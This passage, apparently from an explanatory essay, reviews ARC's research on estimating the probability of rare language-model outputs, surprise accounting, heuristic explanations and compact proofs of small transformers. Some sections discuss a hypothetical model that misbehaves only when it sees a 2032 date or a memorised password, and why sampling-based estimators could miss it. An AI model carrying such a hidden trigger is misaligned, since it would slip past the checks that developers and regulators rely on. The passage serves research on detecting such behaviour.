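1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation vector for each. Rescale and rotate the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which statisticians call whitening.
2. Find the shortest vector in this new space that would make the model output the target, and take its direction as d.
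3. Split each recorded vector into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of these combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. With 2¹⁶ activations, there are 2³² combinations, the same as the number of runs Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. For a given b, the combination produces the target when a lies within a certain range, so the computer can sort the a's once and count how many fall in the range for each b, instead of checking every combination.

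The combinations rely on a and b being independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a². Then a and b are uncorrelated, but a = 0 never occurs with b = 1. Recombining them as if they were independent would produce that pair 2/9 of the time. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows, and attribute this to the independence assumption.

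QLD uses less of the network's structure than either search method does. It treats everything before the final layer as a black box that turns inputs into vectors, and it computes no gradients through those layers.

### Searching wins, with some help from the answers

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is p̂, the loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

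The loss is zero when the estimate is right, and it depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an estimate ten times too high has the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. At a factor of 100, it is 3.6 for an estimate that is too high and 94.4 for one that is too low. This asymmetry suits a safety test, because missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

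But the methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton changed every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss. They left each token out of the fit used to score it, but that fit still used the true probabilities of the other tokens.

After this adjustment, both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than the best constant guess. Wu and Hilton also use that guess to represent plain sampling, because nearly all of plain sampling's estimates were zero before the adjustment. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and probably responding more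 to combinations of tokens. The results also varied a lot between input distributions.

Matolcsi writes in *Low Probability Estimation* that the work "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods", meaning ARC's. QLD was the method closest to ARC's ideas, because it assumes independence and calculates what follows, but it lost to a baseline that interested ARC less. The gap might have been wider if Wu and Hilton had put more effort into the search methods. ARC says they didn't implement more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, because they were more excited about extrapolation.

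QLD did worse than searching, but it relies on one simple independence assumption about the final layer, so the result gives little evidence about how well a better model of the whole network could do. Hilton agrees that the search methods are in the lead, but says that the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

### The objection to the adjustment

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody could make Wu and Hilton's adjustment in practice, because it requires the true probabilities of other rare outputs. A developer who could measure those would not need an estimator.

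The adjustment also hides different faults in different methods. If QLD overestimated every probability by a factor of 500, setting a to 1/500 would remove the error. If a search method returned zero for half the tokens, b would replace each zero with a reasonable small number. The final loss therefore measures how well a method's estimates track the true probabilities after correction, and is only weak evidence of whether the original estimates were right.

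Parulekar and Liu wanted a loss that could score a zero without any adjustment. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss starts from

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate, adding up the distance from the true probability at each point. When α is positive, distances at points nearer zero count for more, so α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalises both about equally, and at higher values it penalises underestimates more. The small number ε stops the loss from becoming infinite at zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also multiply the result by p^(α−2), so that a given relative error counts about equally however rare the output is.

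They reran the comparison on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities, and added their own method, GA-AMLS. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results over those Wu and Hilton reported. The table shows the average losses, and lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
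|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Both search methods now come last, mainly because they often found no input that triggered the target and so returned zero. Their losses depend heavily on how the formula treats those zeros. With Parulekar and Liu's settings at α = 2, a zero produces a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. A single zero with the larger loss among 256 tokens raises the average by more than 100,000. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that a larger ε would make the losses much smaller, and at the largest values they tried, the ranking of the search methods against the others shifts.

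So the table shows that the search methods often fail to find a trigger, which Wu and Hilton's adjustment had concealed. It doesn't show that they are inaccurate when they do find one. A zero is still informative, because a sensible user would take it to mean that the output is probably rare, not impossible. But without the true probabilities, the user wouldn't know what number to use instead.

Matolcsi's conclusion therefore depends partly on the scoring. Without the adjustment, QLD, the method inspired by ARC's ideas, beats both search methods at every model size. But its estimates aren't good. It tends to overestimate, and the error is greatest for the rarest outputs. At α = 1.5, its average loss on the 1-layer model is the same as if every estimate were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, compared with about 100 for GA-AMLS. A few very bad estimates can raise the average a lot, so the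 typical error may be smaller.

### Splitting in activation space

In Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the final layer's activations instead of the text.

They first run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations and whiten them. They model each whitened coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, which looks like a Gaussian but produces extreme values more often. As with the image classifiers, the score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit.

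At each level, the method keeps the best-scoring 40 per cent of its 2,000 activations, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves each one 900 times in small random steps. The steps favour activations that are likely under the fitted distribution. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 41 million moves.

Each GA-AMLS move requires only the last step of the network's computation, but one estimate on the 2-layer model still took 408 seconds, compared with 1.33 for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. GA-AMLS also did roughly 40 times as much arithmetic as MHIS and more than 100 times as much as ITGIS. Wu and Hilton had given their methods similar amounts of compute, whereas GA-AMLS used much more than the search methods it outperformed.

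Whether GA-AMLS beats QLD depends on the penalty for underestimates. When α is 1.5, GA-AMLS wins clearly on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, and the two are nearly tied on the 2-layer model. The hexadecimal strings cause that near-tie; without them, the averages would be about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. When α is 2, QLD wins at all three sizes because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the heaviest penalties. GA-AMLS is less biased overall, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low.

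QLD's advantage at α = 2 is poor evidence that it describes the network better. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD's false alarms to GA-AMLS's occasional large underestimates. But a method could get the same protection against underestimates by multiplying all its estimates by 500, which would add no information about which outputs are dangerous.

The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² runs, so the measured value has a standard error of about 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. It still led at all three model sizes for tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, with probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million. QLD did better on the larger models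 for tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times. GA-AMLS's advantage is thus mostly confined to the rarer outputs, which matter most here.

### When the fitted distribution is wrong

GA-AMLS estimates how often the model would output the target if activations followed the fitted distribution. Activations from real inputs may follow a different distribution, and splitting can't correct for the difference.

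Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the tails of the fitted distribution were on the 2-layer model. For 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution, they counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. There were 11 with a Gaussian, 1 with their standard Student-t distribution, and none with an even heavier tail. The effect was much smaller on two other input distributions. These are small samples, with one run per token, but they show that the choice of tail can change an estimate by several orders of magnitude.

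They chose the standard setting by testing on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are common enough to measure by sampling. A developer could do the same with a new model, but would still have to assume that a setting that works for these outputs also works for outputs thousands of times rarer.

Like QLD, GA-AMLS assumes independence, but between all the whitened coordinates rather than between two parts of the activation. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and tried a distribution in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together. It removed the one remaining severe underestimate in the hexadecimal test. This suggests that some of the failures come from dependence between coordinates, although one token is weak evidence.

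Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem. Parulekar and Liu ran both extrapolation methods five times on each of 264 targets, and variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2 per cent of the variation in the errors. Five runs could therefore give nearly the same answer and all be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The extreme activations found by GA-AMLS also may not correspond to any text that a person could type.

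### How much understanding the methods used

None of these methods identifies a feature or a circuit. Hilton describes the search methods as black-box and QLD as white-box, meaning that it uses the model's internals, but he calls the distinction "a little bit arbitrary". The search methods compute gradients through every layer, whereas QLD and GA-AMLS use only the last one. The comparison therefore can't show that a deeper understanding of a network is unnecessary, because it included no method based on such an understanding.

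It does show that very little understanding can produce a rough estimate in an easy setting. The setting was easy because the models were tiny, the tokens in each input were independent, and the event was a single output token. ARC points out that a developer could block a single token with a filter, and that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long replies or actions in the world. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies rare events in longer text by sampling whole replies. ITGIS requires independent input tokens. QLD and GLD could work on realistic prompts unchanged, but nobody has shown that their assumptions would hold there.

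Search has a limit that more realistic tests would make worse. An importance sampler returns an estimate above zero only if at least one of its samples triggers the output, so getting a useful estimate is at least as hard as finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 apparently random bits. No existing computer can find an input that produces a particular string, but estimating the string's probability is easy, because it is 2⁻²⁵⁶ if the output behaves like 256 fair coin tosses. Wu and Hilton call extrapolation "non-constructive" because it can give a probability without producing an example.

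The coin-toss assumption is reasonable for SHA-256 because cryptographers designed it to have no exploitable pattern and have spent decades looking for one. Training, by contrast, fills a language model with patterns that help it predict text. Some of these patterns will make activations depend on one another in ways that a fitted distribution doesn't capture.

Hilton's model that misbehaves only in 2032 would be hard for both approaches. A search has to find a document convincing enough to trigger the behaviour. QLD and GA-AMLS don't need the document, but they model activations using ordinary samples. If the misbehaviour depends on a direction in the final layer that stays at zero in all of those samples, QLD can't produce the misbehaviour by recombining them, and GA-AMLS has no data for estimating how often it occurs. Evidence of a separate branch for 2032 would be in the weights of the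 earlier layers, which neither method examines.

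## How can an explanation be graded if no human has to read it?

An estimator that looked for the 2032 branch in a network's earlier layers would need some explanation of what those layers compute. If nobody can read that explanation, it has to be graded without a reader's judgement, and ARC proposes using surprise accounting to do this. The explanations graded this way depend on an assumption about independence.

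### Assuming independence until someone finds a dependence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they can't find a proof. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians can easily estimate how many there are below a given number. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

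The two events aren't quite independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is only 1/3. Correcting for divisibility by every prime raises the estimate by 32 per cent, to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

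Christiano and colleagues call the starting assumption the presumption of independence. Without any information about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y],

and revise the estimate if someone points out a relation. ARC's heuristic explanations combine this assumption with ordinary deduction. They are usually much easier to find than proofs, because a proof has to rule out every relation that could change the answer.

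The same calculation for x and x + 1 predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculation also gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a dependence.

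Some dependences are much harder to notice. By the same kind of argument, we would expect a³ + b³ = c³ to have about three solutions in positive whole numbers with a and b below a million. A search up to a million finds none, but that would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so it is only weak evidence against the argument. In fact the equation has no solutions, because a fixed formula would generate every large solution from a smaller one, and there are no small ones.

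Interpretability researchers already make similar assumptions informally. ARC's June 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds another in a later layer. Researchers explain the later neuron by the earlier one and, unless somebody finds a third neuron that cancels the signal, assume that none does.

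### The missing estimator

To use such arguments automatically, ARC needs a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Suppose one argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when k apparently unrelated conditions all hold, each with probability 1/2. The program should return 2⁻ᵏ. If a second argument shows that two of the conditions almost always hold or fail together, the estimate should roughly double. A proof checker never has to combine arguments like this, because one proof is enough to establish a claim.

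Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. It should return the right value for a constant, give estimates that add up correctly, and be consistent with proofs. Adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering relevant ones, shouldn't change its estimate. When no argument relates two quantities, it should estimate their product by multiplying their individual estimates.

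They know of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate returns the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no facts, A and B. Exactly one of "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither" is true, so the four estimates should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. A more serious candidate tracks the correlations identified in the arguments, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. In a later research update, ARC still called the heuristic estimator a "hypothetical algorithm".

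### Counting the surprise

Surprise accounting takes its unit from information theory, in which an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads is 1 bit and ten heads in a row are 10 bits. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An explanation's score is the sum of two terms, and a lower score is better. The first counts how often something in the explanation works out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. Adding arbitrary details to make an explanation fit increases the first term, and leaving things unexplained increases the second.

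ARC illustrates this with a small circuit that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, using seven AND and OR gates. The bottom half does the same to the same eight inputs with seven more gates, and a final gate combines the two results. Some of the wires have NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

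Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE. The surprise is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise. All 256 outputs together carry 106.25 bits, which brings the total to 107.25 bits.

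The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two halves. For each of the eight pairs of wires coming from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. For each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences take 1 bit each, which makes 16 bits with the OR gate. The coincidences imply that matching wires tend to have opposite values. The correlation is −1 at the first layer and roughly halves at each later layer, because it persists if the two matching gates are of different types and disappears if they are the same. At the final gate it is −0.125. The two wires there are both FALSE with probability 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.21875, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. That leaves 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.

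Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds another 7 bits. "A AND B" is false exactly when "NOT A, OR NOT B" is true, so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half therefore always outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate must output TRUE and there is no surprise left.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
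|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then made the rest match it, which fixed about 23 binary choices. There is no reason to expect an explanation with a lower total. In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but for large networks ARC expects proofs to become unworkable.

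The pattern of NOT gates provides 15 of the final 23 bits, but on its own it improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit. An automated search that kept only ideas that clearly improved the score right away could stop at 107 and never find the full explanation. ARC hopes to search by gradient descent, adjusting the free parameters of a general-purpose explanation to reduce the total surprise while the network is training.

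For rare outputs, the hope is that a low-surprise explanation of common behaviour will also be right about uncommon behaviour. In Hilton's example, someone knows only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 per cent of inputs. The 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input. But he expects that an explanation found this way may need further adjustment to focus on the tail, and says ARC has considered objectives other than surprise for that purpose.

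### The choice of reference class

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a statistical method for choosing the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Hilton agrees that the basic idea is the same but says the problems are different. If the data are the 256 inputs with their outputs, minimum description length would choose a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the complicated circuit is given, and the goal is to explain why it always outputs TRUE.

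To count the bits, however, we have to decide what else the circuit might have been. The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify only because ARC assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. ARC also assumed that each wire was as likely to have a NOT gate as not. Together these assumptions define a reference class, the set of circuits from which we treat this one as a random draw.

A different reference class can change how explanations rank. Suppose NOT gates normally appear on only one wire in ten. Two matching wires then differ with probability 0.18, so each of the eight differences takes 2.47 bits instead of 1, while each of the seven agreements takes only 0.29. The pattern of NOT gates now takes about 22 bits instead of 15. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, the third explanation totals about 114 bits, which is worse than the 107.25 for noticing the OR gate alone.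 The full explanation is still easily the best at about 30 bits, up from 23 in ARC's calculation.

Hilton concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this makes surprise accounting harder to formalize. ARC would like to allow explanations that use several reference classes, perhaps even subjective ones that don't correspond to any precise probability distribution, but he says the core problem is unresolved. The choice matters less when one explanation is far better than the others, as in the circuit, and more when deciding whether an explanation is complete, because that requires comparing two totals that both depend on the reference class.

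### Small networks as a test

In early 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks for testing ideas about complete understanding. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update their hidden neurons after each item. Each performs one of four simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to *candle-mi 0.1.8*, a software library that supports the collection, the others are finding the median, finding the median's position, and a task called longest cycle.

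In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which also use small networks, solvers have to work out what algorithm a network has learned. ARC wants an explanation to include a number as well. It holds that explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, that is, one computed from the weights rather than from sampled runs.

ARC grades these estimates in two ways. One compares an estimate's mean squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The other is surprise accounting, and ARC says a network is fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. ARC considers matching sampling the easier goal and the more relevant one for rare outputs, and has increasingly concentrated on it.

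The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its task is to pick the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two, so it only has to compare them. It gets this wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC showed that the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and that in each wedge the network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive a₀ and a₁ that differ between wedges. In four of the wedges the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁. The sliver contains about one input in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

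This is a small but real case of estimating a fairly rare output from a network's weights. The estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four safe wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total, about 40 bits, plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training.

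Checking every region separately won't work for much larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network reads more items. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC thinks it understands this network more or less fully, though it is less sure than for the smaller network.

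The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest positive number so far, leaving out the latest, and another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of various earlier ones. ARC used these ideas to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but it has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the trained network. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC can't yet account for the errors in its approximations.

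ARC therefore has no adequate mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat here, since 10,000 runs are enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has offered it as an open challenge. Readers have since described more of what the neurons do, and one found a formula that fits several of them well. To get an estimate from this, they would have to deduce the correlations between neurons from the weights, instead of measuring them on sample inputs. (ARC's public contest of 2026, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, uses networks with random weights instead.)

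### Readability and memorised facts

Neither of ARC's two tests depends on whether anyone can read the explanation. What people know about the neurons of the 432-parameter network is easy to follow but isn't enough to calculate the accuracy, so a readable explanation can fail. There is less evidence that an unreadable explanation can pass, because a patient reader can follow the successful ones, which researchers worked out largely by hand for the circuit and the two smallest networks. ARC regards this kind of manual analysis as a warm-up for an algorithmic approach, which it describes as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

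The tests also require more than an accurate description of behaviour. The surprise-accounting code in *candle-mi 0.1.8* measures how often a predictor agrees with the network, and doesn't count bits. A program that finds the second-largest number would agree with the 432-parameter network on 95.3 per cent of inputs. It doesn't use the weights, so it can't explain why the network is wrong on the other 4.7 per cent.

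Grading an estimate only by its error creates another loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires estimates to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. If there are enough contexts, a list of all the answers would be too long. Surprise accounting is less vulnerable, because writing down a surprising answer adds as many bits to the explanation as it removes from the surprise that remains.

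But a list of the answers may be the best explanation of memorised facts. Suppose a network has memorised the birthdays of 1,000 invented people, chosen at random. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to record, so a lookup table takes about 8,500 bits and leaves no surprise. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total of length and surprise. If a network had instead learned a general method for adding two-digit numbers, a table of all 10,000 sums would take about 76,000 bits, and an explanation of the method should be far shorter.

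Having no explanation of the birthdays also scores 8,500 bits by the same arithmetic, because that is how surprising it would be for a network to get them all right by chance. The lookup table and the empty explanation therefore get the same grade, and both would meet ARC's standard for full understanding if training supplied about 8,500 bits of optimisation. But the network's estimated accuracy is 100% under the table and 1 in 365 under the empty explanation.

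Scoring an explanation by its length plus the remaining surprise is a problem for rare outputs that depend on a memorised fact, such as an arbitrary password that triggers harmful behaviour. Removing the password from the explanation saves as many bits as it adds to the remaining surprise, so the total stays the same. If the explanation is graded only on sampled inputs that never include the password, removing it improves the score. Either way, leaving out the password could make the estimate of the harmful output's probability far too low.

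## Do heuristic explanations stay short where proofs grow too long?

A proof that a network never produces a harmful output has to cover every input, so it can't miss a password that triggers one. But ARC expects proofs about large networks to be unworkable. Its main evidence comes from a project it funded, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers. The shorter they made a proof, the less accuracy it guaranteed.

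### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the input. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them. A record of those runs proves the network's exact accuracy, but it is very long. A compact proof guarantees some level of accuracy with less computation. The researchers had to work out how the network finds the largest number before they could write one.

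They found that the attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of one, then copies the numbers to the output according to their weights. If 63 and 62 appear with two much smaller numbers, 63 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 62 gets nearly all the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This allows a proof to skip most inputs. Suppose the input is 10, 20, 63, 5. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the proof keeps the final 5 fixed. Suppose the network is right on every input that ends in 5 and otherwise contains only 63s, 10s and 5s, and is also right when 20s replace the 10s. A mathematical property of attention then guarantees that it is right on the original input, which contains both 10 and 20. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and assumes the least favourable order for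 each. This "cubic" proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and still guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues stopped checking every combination of three. They grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed that the most damaging one was present. They tried 102 strategies. The table shows five, with the guarantees averaged over the 151 networks.

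| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without an averaging step | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Group the smaller numbers and simplify two sets of weights | 61.0% | 2 million |

The averaging step shows how understanding a network can improve a guarantee while adding almost nothing to the proof's length. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of a sum whose two terms are −y and y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives −10, because it uses y = 10 for the first term and y = 0 for the second. Someone who knows that the second term depends almost entirely on y can remove this error by adding that term's average value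 for each y to the first term before taking the worst case. In the real networks, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers are still needed to describe a network's behaviour once a proof's account of its structure is accepted. The count is about a billion for the proof that runs every input, 16,000 for the cubic proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones, so the shorter proofs generally used more understanding. A given proof strategy also tended to guarantee more for networks that fitted the researchers' simplified account more closely, which suggests that the quality of the understanding mattered too.

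### Why the errors compound

The simplified account is very good but not exact. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and in the product, the pattern that represents a number's size is about 620 times larger than the next largest pattern. The rest looks like noise. Multiplying the matrices out would show that this noise is small, but a shorter proof has to avoid some of that multiplication. It can simplify each matrix separately and bound each error, but then it has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way.

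Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides by the same team, puts the size of one such error at about 1.8. Multiplying some of the matrices together before taking the worst case gives an upper bound of 5.7. Treating every matrix separately gives a bound of 97, more than 50 times the true value. Gross and colleagues report that this last approach makes the guarantee trivial, even though the simplified account is still nearly right.

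More layers make this worse. Suppose a layer adds up 100 unrelated errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The worst possible total is 100, but a typical total is about 10, because most of the errors cancel. If every layer makes the limit ten times too large, and these factors multiply, the limit is 10 billion times too large after ten layers. The Topos Institute slides list this exponential growth among the open problems.

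Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks, with mixed results. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) finds that a previously unexplained layer in networks that do clock arithmetic approximates an integral, and supports this with a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tests explanations of 100 networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. One explanation guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half the networks but gave no guarantee above 0 per cent for the rest, and another gave none for any of them.

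The paper on group operations counts the zeros as a success for the method because they reveal networks that nobody fully understands. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability research, also approves of compact proofs because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. I think this is right when a proof succeeds, but a zero is harder to interpret because compounding errors can also ruin the guarantee from a good explanation.

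Until recently, researchers had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across many layers at once. If ε is the limit on the error after one layer, the limit after the next is

Kε + the new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. With K = 2 and a new error of 1 at each layer, the limit after ten layers is 1,023. In the paper's experiments, which mainly use a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives a meaningful guarantee for part of a single layer but none for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, face a similar limit. They certify how closely an interpretable substitute matches a language model one layer at a time, because their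 tools can't yet handle the full model.

### Treating the noise as random

ARC proposes estimating the errors instead of bounding them. In the example of 100 unrelated errors, a heuristic explanation would use the typical total of 10 unless someone found a reason for the errors to line up. ARC argues that a proof can't do this because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. Gross and colleagues also suggest using typical-case estimates to avoid the problem.

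In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) tried this on a transformer with the same design. The network takes ten different numbers from a set of 64, so it has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, which would take 17 years to check at a billion per second. The estimator predicts the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability the network gives to the right answer.

For each possible largest number, Wu calculates almost exactly how the attention scores vary across inputs. He then estimates how much weight the largest number gets by treating the scores as independent, and estimates the network's final probabilities by treating the contributions to each output as independent. To keep the calculation manageable, he represents each distribution by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth, and so on.

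The estimate was 0.99992, compared with a measured value of 0.99990. This is much closer than any of the short proofs, although the error rate it implies is about a fifth too low. Wu also tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, and those estimates were too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average. An estimator that overstates accuracy is a safety concern, and unlike a proof, it gives no bound on its error.

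The estimate took about 3 seconds on Wu's computer. If n is the number of possible values, k the number of inputs and b the number of values used to represent each distribution, the costs grow as follows:

- cubic proof: n³k²
- Wu's estimator: n³ + n² log k · b² log b

Doubling the input length from 10 to 20 quadruples the computation needed for the proof, but adds only about 30 per cent to the second part of the estimator's computation and nothing to the first. Computation still grows with the cube of n for both methods. The estimator therefore scales better with longer inputs, but its main advantage over the cubic proof is accuracy. For inputs of length four, the only proof that guaranteed more than 95.3 per cent was the one that ran every possible input, which nobody could do for inputs of length ten.

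It is less clear that Wu's explanation is short by ARC's own measure, surprise accounting. By that measure, it should use no more bits than roughly the number of parameters in the network, about 8,500. Wu hadn't done the full count but strongly suspected the explanation exceeded this limit. His result is therefore good evidence that treating noise as random can avoid the compounding errors, but weaker evidence that the explanation stays short.

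### Can an explanation be larger than the network?

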